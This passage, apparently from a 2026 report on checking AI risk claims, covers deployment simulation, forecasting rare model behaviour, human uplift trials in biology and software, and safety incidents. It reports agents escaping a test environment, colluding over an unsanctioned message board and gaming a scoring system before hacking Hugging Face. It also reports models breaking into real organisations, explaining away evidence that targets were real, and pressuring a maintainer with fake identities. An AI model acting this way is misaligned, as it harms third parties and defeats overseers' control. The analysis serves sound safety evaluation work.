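Williams and colleagues tested the simulation method on four GPT-5 releases, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, though the forecasts used a version of the method that was changed after the model's release. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts correctly predicted 7.

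Predicting the size of a rate was harder. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so assuming that each rate would stay the same might also give a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat that assumption on only 11 of 20 kinds, and its average score on the planned statistical test was no better. It did better on the kinds whose rates changed a lot, where a developer most needs a forecast, beating the assumption on 8 of 11.

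The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the software used for the simulation and for the public product. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging, but a developer usually can't check how well its simulation matches the product until after release.

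Deployment simulation replaces the assumption in K that invented scenarios resemble real use with a more plausible one, that future conversations will resemble recent ones. OpenAI now uses it alongside fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and attempts to provoke misbehaviour (*How we measure alignment*, 2026).

The new assumption can fail too. The main study left out business customers, developers who connect to the models directly, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to share their data. People may also bring different tasks to a more capable model. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although updates to the product's instructions may explain some of this.

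New tools are a harder problem. If the earlier model couldn't send email, none of its conversations show how the new model would use email. Even with familiar tools, the simulation has to supply realistic results for every command, and a long programming task can involve hundreds. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems instead could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to imitate the tools, and tested it on about 120,000 programming sessions by OpenAI employees. When the imitator had only basic information, a GPT-5.4 judge mistook its version for the real one 11.6% of the time. When it had the original session, the matching code, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing. A more capable model might still notice the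 imitation.

Outsiders can use a less accurate form of the method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates from WildChat were typically off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. An independent auditor could use WildChat to check a developer's claims about common misbehaviour, but not claims about tasks that people only began giving to models later.

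### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

A sample of real conversations can still be too small to reveal rare misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues set out to detect new misbehaviour that occurred in at least about 0.003% of ChatGPT traffic. A sample sized for that threshold could miss misbehaviour just below it, which would still occur almost 30,000 times in a billion replies.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) proposes a way to estimate such risks from a much smaller sample. The method measures each query's "elicitation probability" rather than counting failures. This is the chance that the model would show the behaviour if it answered the query once. For a specific forbidden text, an evaluator can calculate it from the probability the model gives each successive token, even if the model never produces that text during the test.

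The forecast has three steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of every query in the sample.
2. Take the highest values and fit a curve to how the maximum grows as the number of queries increases.
3. Extend the curve to the number of queries expected after release.

The curve comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate things like the worst flood in a century. If p is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, the relationship is approximately:

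−log p = C × n^(−s)

The evaluator estimates the constants C and s from the sample. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same fraction.

Suppose an evaluator tries 1,000 queries and finds that the highest elicitation probability is one in a billion (10^−9) and the tenth highest is one in a trillion (10^−12). The tenth highest of 1,000 is roughly what we would expect as the maximum of 100, so a tenfold increase in queries multiplied −log₁₀ p by 0.75, from 12 to 9. For a million queries, the evaluator applies this factor three more times and gets 3.8, or a probability of about 1 in 6,300. A user who sent that worst query once would probably see nothing wrong, but an attacker who found it and sent it 10,000 times would have about an 80% chance of success.

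The model would almost certainly have shown no failures in the original test, so counting failures would not have revealed this. But the forecast is sensitive to the fitted curve. If the factor were 0.7 instead of 0.75, the worst query in a million would have a probability of about 1 in 1,200, and if it were 0.8, about 1 in 41,000. A factor fitted to a handful of extreme values could easily be off by 0.05.

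Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemicals and attempts to gain power, at up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. They suggest adding uncertainty estimates and checking whether each forecast's sample reaches far enough into the extreme tail for the curve to apply. A developer could also keep measuring the highest elicitation probability after release and update the forecast as real queries come in.

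The method assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries are representative for many kinds of risk, and suggest sampling them from earlier use or from a small trial release. That seems reasonable for accidents in ordinary use, but much less so for attackers, who keep changing the queries that almost work. To account for attackers, an evaluator could search deliberately for the worst queries, but would then have to assume that this search is at least as good as theirs.

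## Trials with people: whether test scores predict real help

The tests described so far mostly score a model working alone, but many risk claims are about what a person could do with the model's help. A developer who supports such a claim with a benchmark score assumes that people can get help of that quality from the model and act on it. Researchers can check this by giving a model to some people and only the internet to others, then comparing what they achieve.

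Uplift is the difference in performance between people who have a model and people who don't. A benchmark measures neither group, so a model can score highly and still give no uplift. People with a model can even do worse than people without one. Partly for this reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term, because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

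### Patients who consult a model

A 2025 experiment by Bean and others (not the benchmark review described earlier) found a large gap between a model's score and the help it gave. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model diagnosed 95% of cases correctly when it worked alone from descriptions written by doctors. When people used it as a medical assistant, only 34% could identify the right condition, which was no better than people who had no model.

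The gap of 61 percentage points compares the model with its users, so it is not a measure of uplift, which was roughly zero. Raman and colleagues divide the gap between three assumptions in the original test:

- Patients describe their symptoms as completely and precisely as doctors do (12 points).
- One question and one answer are a fair substitute for a conversation (19 points).
- When the model reaches the right diagnosis, so does the patient (30 points).

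They call the assumptions about descriptions and conversations "task assumptions", because these assumptions concern how closely the test resembles real use. Researchers can check them with records of conversations. The assumption that patients reach the model's diagnosis is an "outcome assumption", which researchers can check only by observing what people do. By this account, a more realistic benchmark could close at most 31 of the 61 points.

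The exact split may depend on the order in which researchers change the conditions. For example, a vague description might matter less in a conversation, where the model can ask for missing details. The distinction still helps researchers decide what to test next. Raman and colleagues recommend checking task assumptions first, then running behavioural studies or randomised trials for the outcome assumptions that matter most.

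*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) proposes that benchmark designers publish a "BenchmarkCard" listing the assumptions in their test. According to the paper, designers can fill in the card without predicting how anyone will use the benchmark. Someone considering a particular use then checks which assumptions hold for that use. The card would supply part of K, the list of facts that connect a score to a claim.

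The 61-point figure doesn't apply to misuse. A would-be attacker may be as bad as a patient at knowing which details to mention, but may also be more determined, and can keep consulting the model for months. To find out how much a model would help with weapons, researchers need trials in which people use it for similar work.

### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Two studies published in February 2026 tested novices on biology that could be relevant to weapons, and their main results look contradictory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied work that people can do entirely on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the research organisation Active Site's laboratory trial, whose results virologists and superforecasters had tried to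 predict.

| | Computer study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices, 47 of them with science or engineering backgrounds | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates |
| Work | Problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks |
| Comparison group | Internet without language models | Internet without language models |
| Models | Mainly from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | The same generation, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 added late in the trial |
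| Success without a model | About 5% of answers correct | 6.6% completed all three core tasks |
| Success with a model | Over 17% of answers correct | 5.2% completed all three core tasks |
| Comparison (95% confidence interval) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

A risk ratio divides one success rate by the other, while an odds ratio divides the odds, so the two ratios are on different scales. A success rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying these odds by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18%, roughly 3.6 times the original. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe novices with models as "4.16× more accurate", and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, repeats the figure in that form. The mistake is small here but would be serious at higher rates. Starting from 50%, the same odds ratio gives 81%, only 1.6 times as high.

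On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices in the computer study scored 5.1% without a model and 27.7% with one. Experts without models scored 22.2%, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The written and multiple-choice results also come from only ten people, who alternated between working with and without models in a fixed pattern. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned the other 47 participants, who did the longer programming and design tasks.

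Many participants would have done better by copying a model's answer. On a molecular biology test, novices using models scored 25.3%, while a model alone scored 49.2%. Novices using models beat the models alone on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult general questions, but a few participants had found questions from that benchmark online.

Access to a model made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%. The researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions. They had also given everyone the scientific paper that the task was based on, so the result is weak evidence about how much a model would help someone who had to find the paper.

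In the laboratory, models seemed to help with parts of the work. Of the novices with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059), and those with models succeeded about six days earlier. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025, below the usual cut-off for statistical significance). The group with models was also ahead on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

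The two studies used much the same models, so the models' age can't explain why the studies differ. The kind of work is a likelier explanation. In the computer study, 80.5% of the novices with models reported getting direct answers to key questions, and they could submit those answers. In the laboratory study, participants still had to do the work by hand, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Skills such as judging whether cells look healthy may be easier to learn from a video than from text.

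The laboratory participants may also have used the models badly. Of those with access, 40% never uploaded a picture of their work. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, did not do measurably better at growing cells. The models also made mistakes that a novice would have had trouble noticing, such as often recommending the wrong materials for a DNA assembly task.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university-level biology could gain more from AI models than novices could, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of the models, but they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Neither study can therefore support a claim about a well-funded team of specialists, which is one of Anthropic's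 two threat models for biological weapons. One of the laboratory trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), expects trials with experts to be much harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define.

The laboratory trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and participants did not have to combine the tasks into a single project. It was also harder in some ways, because participants could not get help from other people or study outside their four-hour sessions. We don't know which differences matter more, so the trial could understate or overstate the risk.

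### What a null result can rule out

When a trial finds no significant difference, there may be no effect, or the trial may have been too small to detect one. Statistical power is the chance that a trial would produce a significant result if an effect of a given size were real. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of novices would complete the core tasks without a model and 40.4% with one. This required about 75 people in each group.

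The work was much harder than Active Site had assumed, and only nine of the 153 participants completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance (its statistical power) of detecting an odds ratio of 2, equivalent to an increase in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Its power to detect an odds ratio of 3, or an increase to about 17%, was 73%. By a standard formula, a trial with 80% power to detect the smaller increase would need around 320 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had.

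A developer that wants to rule out a given amount of uplift shouldLook at the confidence interval, because a finding of "no significant uplift" doesn't show how large an effect is still possible. Here, the result is consistent with a risk ratio of up to 2.62. If the developer's threshold is a fivefold increase in novices' success, the trial supports the conclusion that these models were below it, at least for this kind of person and work. If the threshold is a doubling, the trial can't settle the question.

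The result is still some evidence against a large benefit from the models. Suppose we start out thinking that the models are equally likely to have no effect or to triple the odds of success. Four of the nine successes were in the group with models, which lowers the probability of a tripling from 50% to about 14%. If we instead compare no effect with a doubling of the odds, the probability of a doubling falls only to about 30%.

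Researchers can get more information from the same number of people by measuring how far each person progressed. Hong and colleagues did this and estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people reach later steps. But using this result in a risk claim also requires assuming that people who get further would eventually finish.

Recruiting more people is slow, and dividing them between several questions removes much of the benefit. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of a pre-release model in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. Its organisers invited over 7,000 people and got 527 usable "red teams", in which non-experts play attackers. Dividing these between four domains and three experimental conditions leaves an average of about 44 teams in each group. That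 could be plenty if the outcome is a detailed score that varies little between people, but not if the outcome is success at a task that people rarely complete.

### Developers who thought they were faster

An easier way to estimate uplift is to ask people how much a model helps them, as Anthropic did when it surveyed 16 employees about automated research. METR compared such self-reports with measured results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers chose 246 tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them faster, and overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average.

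METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In a February update, METR (2026) reported that ten developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

But METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because some of the people and tasks that would benefit most from AI were missing. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.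 Random assignment could not correct for the developers' choices, because they made them before METR assigned the tasks.

Self-reported gains are much larger than measured ones. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. Participants in the second trial took 18% less time with AI, which made them about 1.2 times as fast. The survey covered different people and somewhat newer tools, so exaggeration may not explain the whole difference. But the median respondent also thought AI had increased the value of their work by 30% in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown in another group.

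The survey asked about speed and value separately, because someone might use AI to quickly build an attractive chart that they would never have bothered to make without it. The median estimates for value were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions about value. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

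METR has since tried a design in which everyone uses AI. In a pilot published on 30 November, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This design avoids the main problems of the second trial because nobody has to work without AI and everyone has the same task.

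The pilot covers only one task and compares two models, so it doesn't measure the total effect of AI. To estimate how much Fable 5 helps compared with no AI, METR would also need to know how much Opus 4.6 helped.

Participants in all these trials also know whether they have AI, or which model they have, and this may affect how hard they try. The problem was especially serious in a small trial in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), because all five participants had co-written the study. They tried to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, and they finished sooner and recovered from obstacles better with AI agents.

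### Trials of models that are already old

A good trial can take longer than a company is willing to wait. The laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year to prepare and eight weeks to run, during which four new frontier models came out. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Cost was less of an obstacle than time, since the trial cost $1.9 million and LAB-Bench, a widely used biology benchmark, cost an estimated $2.9 million.

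The trial's senior author therefore proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the benchmarks that companies run on each new model. If a trial showed that a model was more dangerous than its scores suggested, the company could strengthen its safeguards. METR acknowledges in its post that this works only if the company can still change the safeguards and the danger in the meantime is tolerable. The first condition fails if the company has published the model's weights, because it can't take them back.

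Such trials can show how much real help a given score implies. In early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But in the laboratory trial, novices with o3 and similar models still mostly failed at the lab work, so an expert-level score on that test doesn't by itself imply a large uplift for novices. The trial can't show how much a model with a higher score would help novices.

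By December 2026, the models in both biology studies were well over a year old. A developer that cites the laboratory trial in a claim about a current model has to assume that the same obstacles would still hold novices back. That assumption is more plausible if people failed because they lacked manual skill, since better written advice might change little. It is less plausible if they failed because the model recommended the wrong materials, since a newer model could correct that even for equally unskilled users. The participants' chat logs and step-by-step results could help distinguish these explanations, and a developer could then test a new model on the mistakes that had stopped people before.

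## Records from deployment: assumptions that turned out false

Researchers can design a trial only around an assumption they have noticed. They discover others when something goes wrong with a model already in use or being tested. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) all published accounts of such failures, which we can compare with what each organisation had previously relied on.

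### A safeguard with a gap

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", relying partly on blocking classifiers. These programs check a model's inputs and outputs and stop it from helping someone make a biological weapon. In its report, Anthropic considered whether attackers could defeat the classifiers with universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that work on a wide range of forbidden requests. It also assumed, without saying so, that the classifiers were running wherever an attacker might reach the model.

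This assumption was false for almost a year. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that the classifiers had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of suspicious conversations, which would normally have revealed the problem.

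Outside companies vetted the contractors, and many of those companies could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat models. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them.

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the gap for misuse. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and another 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

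The search provides good evidence against widespread, obvious misuse, but weaker evidence about a careful attacker who asked only harmless-looking questions. Anthropic could partly check how much the search missed by counting the dangerous red-teaming conversations that Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Anthropic also argues that the conversations were mostly too short to help much with a weapon. Mowshowitz is less sure, because someone stuck on one step may need only one good answer.

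Anthropic found no misuse, but it changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". It acknowledged that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also now thought it more likely that there were other gaps it didn't know about.

The August report describes two other failures of coverage. In April, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained an API key, a code that gives software access to a model. For about two weeks, the key had given access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological classifiers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, describes the second failure. An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. That agent started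 others that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic noticed because of the deletions. It believes the agent made a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

Testing the classifiers harder would not have revealed any of these gaps. Suppose classifiers stop 99% of the harmful requests they check, and 2% of harmful requests come by a route they don't cover. Of 10,000 harmful requests, the classifiers miss 98 and never check 200. Cutting their miss rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the total that get through from 298 to about 210. Covering that route instead would reduce it to 100.

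### Tests that reached real systems

Evaluators often switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. Anthropic accepts that this is safe only if the evaluators contain the test. Evaluators usually assume that nothing the model does can affect anyone outside the test, but in 2026 this assumption proved false in several ways.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices to understand what the agents had done. There were about 1,200 agents, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of that investigation. They were supposed to work separately, but between 7 and 13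 July they communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on the whole test, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a Spanish-language account, reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of them took part in the attack.

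OpenAI had therefore wrongly assumed that the agents couldn't get out and that they couldn't reach each other. The second mistake also affects the statistics, because if 1,200 agents share one method of cheating, an evaluator can't treat their results as 1,200 independent attempts.

OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) notes that an internal OpenAI team had seen the unauthorised communication in late May, before the attack, but nobody escalated it. After the attack, OpenAI quarantined the main model involved and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards.

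Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI's disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. The models did not have to break out of the test environment, because they already had internet access. Anthropic had told them they had none, but there had been a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular.

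The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, but carried on. It obtained passwords or similar credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software to the public, where it ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The model had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the date on the systems was 2026.
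- An internal research model broke into one company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

Mythos 5 caused harm because it thought it was in a test and was wrong about what the test included. Evaluators usually worry instead that a model will behave better when it recognises a test.

Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the tests. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a sample could easily miss them all. A random sample would have to cover about 39% of the runs to have a 95% chance of including at least one of the six. Casar points out that the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, and sees no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed either.

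Anthropic also changed its explanation. On 30 July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its targets are real, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. The change matters for a risk claim because fixing the configuration would be enough if the only problem were a badly configured test, but a reckless model might also do harm elsewhere.

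AISI's test failed because of a different assumption, that its agents would not use their internet access against real people. AISI had given them this access on purpose, partly so that they could download tools. *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI's investigation has found no resulting real-world harm.

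AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed this instruction. It had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and did not reconsider soon enough as the models improved.

Such actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These figures are a poor guide to how often either model would do this elsewhere, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules.

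Anthropic now asks its testing partners to check before every evaluation that the test environment is sealed, confirm that the tasks are solvable, and watch the model's actions as they happen. It also recommends writing "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which is a claim about the environment and was false here. The recommended instruction still applies if someone has left the internet on, although it assumes that the model will obey.

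Closing off the internet may also make a test less realistic, even if it makes it safer. AISI allowed access because human attackers have it, and a model tested without it may look less capable than it would be in an attacker's hands. Containment may also keep getting harder. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

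### A rating with no chapter on hacking

These incidents helped persuade Anthropic to raise its August rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", but the same report has no chapter or rating for hacking. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) lists its three subjects as misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. According to the cybersecurity blog, hacking still had the largest influence on what changed in the report, including Anthropic's plans for keeping users' data and its defences against people who copy its models. Mowshowitz understands the argument that hacking is not catastrophic enough on its own, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with it in practice.

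Because hacking was left out, the "low" rating covers only harm that a model causes through its own misalignment, not harm caused by a criminal who gets an obedient model to attack a hospital. A reader who knows that hacking incidents raised the rating could easily assume it covers both.

Because Mythos 5's hacking ability could help criminals, Anthropic kept it from general release and released the same model under the name Fable 5, with broader safeguards. But the risk report has no chapter on criminal hacking, so outsiders have no stated assumptions about criminal hackers to compare with later events.

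It is also unclear which part of the misalignment argument the incidents weakened. Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. According to a review of the draft that Anthropic had Claude write, senior staff disagreed about whether to raise the rating. Mowshowitz suggests that the incidents should have weakened one step in the argument, the assumption that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, because the company had not noticed its models attacking real organisations.

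### Who misuses the models, and how

Companies also learn about threats from the accounts they shut down. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Those involved included suspected state-sponsored hackers, criminals, spyware vendors and political activists. Several of the hacking cases conflict with assumptions that evaluators could easily make.

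| Possible assumption in a test or risk estimate | What happened in a case Anthropic found |
|---|---|
| Attackers pay for the computing they use | Criminals used a victim's stolen API key for about three weeks |
| Detection ends an attack | AI agents working for a Russian espionage group rebuilt its malicious software whenever security products detected it |
| Each success harms one organisation | A break-in at one software provider gave criminals data from about 200 of its customers |
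| A campaign against many victims takes a skilled team | A political activist with stolen API keys sustained one |
| The model works alone | Agents did much of the work, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data |

The first row affects how evaluators choose a computing budget. AISI's large-budget attempts cost about $10 each on average, but the price hardly matters to a criminal who uses someone else's account. The third row affects estimates like SaferAI's, which multiply the number of successful attacks by the average damage. If AI helps criminals choose victims that hold many other companies' data, the damage per success could rise even if the success rate stayed the same.

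Anthropic also thinks commentators focus too much on AI finding new software flaws. It sees a greater risk in AI speeding up every stage of an attack, from choosing victims to sorting stolen data. One group went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The models in Anthropic's own test incidents didn't find any complex flaws either, and got in through things like weak passwords. A developer that tests only whether a model can find difficult new flaws could therefore underestimate the harm the model might do to poorly protected organisations.

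These cases show that an assumption can fail, but not how often it does. Anthropic chose them because they were notable and new, and states that they are not typical misuse. The cases also do not measure uplift as a randomised trial would, because nobody knows what the same criminals would have achieved without Claude. Anthropic's view that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier is therefore an expert judgement.

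The biological cases fit the usual threat models less well. In *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, McPhillips reports on five cases in which users got around regional restrictions and hid the purpose of their research. One user was working on making bird flu more harmful to mammals. Common Dreams reports that this researcher got only clerical help, from Claude's weakest class of models. Anthropic found no concrete instance of a scientist with harmful aims and accepted that the work might have been for vaccines or treatments, but it still closed the accounts.

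Trials with novices tell us little about people like these, who already had scientific training. The cases also show that biological misuse is hard to count, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same questions. The number of cases therefore depends on how suspicious a company is, and a rise could mean more attackers, more scientists using AI, or a stricter policy.

### Incidents that nobody finds or publishes

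Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models during the period its September report covers. The models' safeguards may be the reason, but Fable 5 came out only in the last few months of the period, and access to Mythos 5 was by invitation. Some misuse may also have gone undetected. Attackers who ran another company's downloadable model on their own computers would not appear in Anthropic's records.

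Even when a company discloses an incident, outsiders usually see only part of the evidence. OpenAI asked Wijk and colleagues to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out related incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Casar complained that Anthropic had not released the logs outsiders would need to test its claim that its normal safeguards would have prevented the three incidents. In its review of the August risk report, Claude objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment.

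According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks outside investigators would need to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. With that access, they could investigate why a model misbehaved and how often it had done so before.

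Companies that search carefully and publish what they find can look more dangerous than companies that do neither. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its safeguard failures. The rivals may have had no such failures, may not have looked for them, or may have kept them private.

A company's silence about failures is more reassuring if it would probably have found and disclosed one. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a company has had a serious failure. If it would have found and published the failure 90% of the time, its silence lowers that chance to about 9%. If it would have done so only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 44%.

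## Requirements traceability in engineering: the practice and the evidence for it

Anthropic's February risk report didn't cover the company's human feedback platforms, so a reviewer could have checked every statement in it and still missed the gap there. Engineers who build aircraft, cars and medical devices also look for missing steps, and requirements traceability is one of their standard methods.

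### Where a requirement comes from

In *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (1994), Gotel and Finkelstein defined traceability as the ability to "describe and follow the life of a requirement" forwards and backwards. Engineers trace a requirement forwards to the design, the code and the tests. To trace backwards, they start with a test or a piece of code, find the requirement behind it, and then look for the person or problem that gave rise to that requirement.

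Gotel and Finkelstein divide a requirement's life at the point where someone writes it into the official specification. For the zoo turnstile described earlier, the later part is easy to follow, because the rule about coins and pushes leads to some code and a few tests. The earlier part may have been a conversation. Perhaps the zoo's manager wanted to stop people getting in free, or an auditor wanted a reliable count of visitors. If the zoo later introduces free entry for children, the engineers need to know which of these was the reason for the rule.

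Gotel and Finkelstein studied traceability problems in practice through focus groups, questionnaires, interviews and observation involving over 100 practitioners, and reviewed over 100 tools. They attributed most of the problems to the period before the specification, which the tools mostly didn't cover. The most common complaint was that people couldn't find or reach those a requirement had come from. When the documents weren't enough, practitioners usually asked someone, and they often considered this essential even when the documents were good. Asking people worked better on small projects than on those split between several teams.

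Early links are hard to recover partly because much of the information is never written down. The people who could record it have little reason to, since the benefit goes to whoever changes the system years later. They also can't predict what that person will want to know, and their interest tends to fade once everyone has signed the specification.

This evidence is mostly practitioners' own accounts, and all 37 people in the focus groups worked for one British company. It shows where engineers thought the problems were, but not how many faults resulted. *The Benefits of Pre-Requirements Specification Traceability* (2022), based on a literature review and a survey of practitioners, found that the benefits of recording these early links depend strongly on the people, their tasks and the project.

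### Empty rows and empty columns

Engineers often record links in a traceability matrix, which is a table with requirements on one side and tests on the other. A small one for the turnstile might look like this:

| Requirement | Test 1: push without paying | Test 2: pay once, push twice | Test 3: check the welcome message |
|---|---|---|---|
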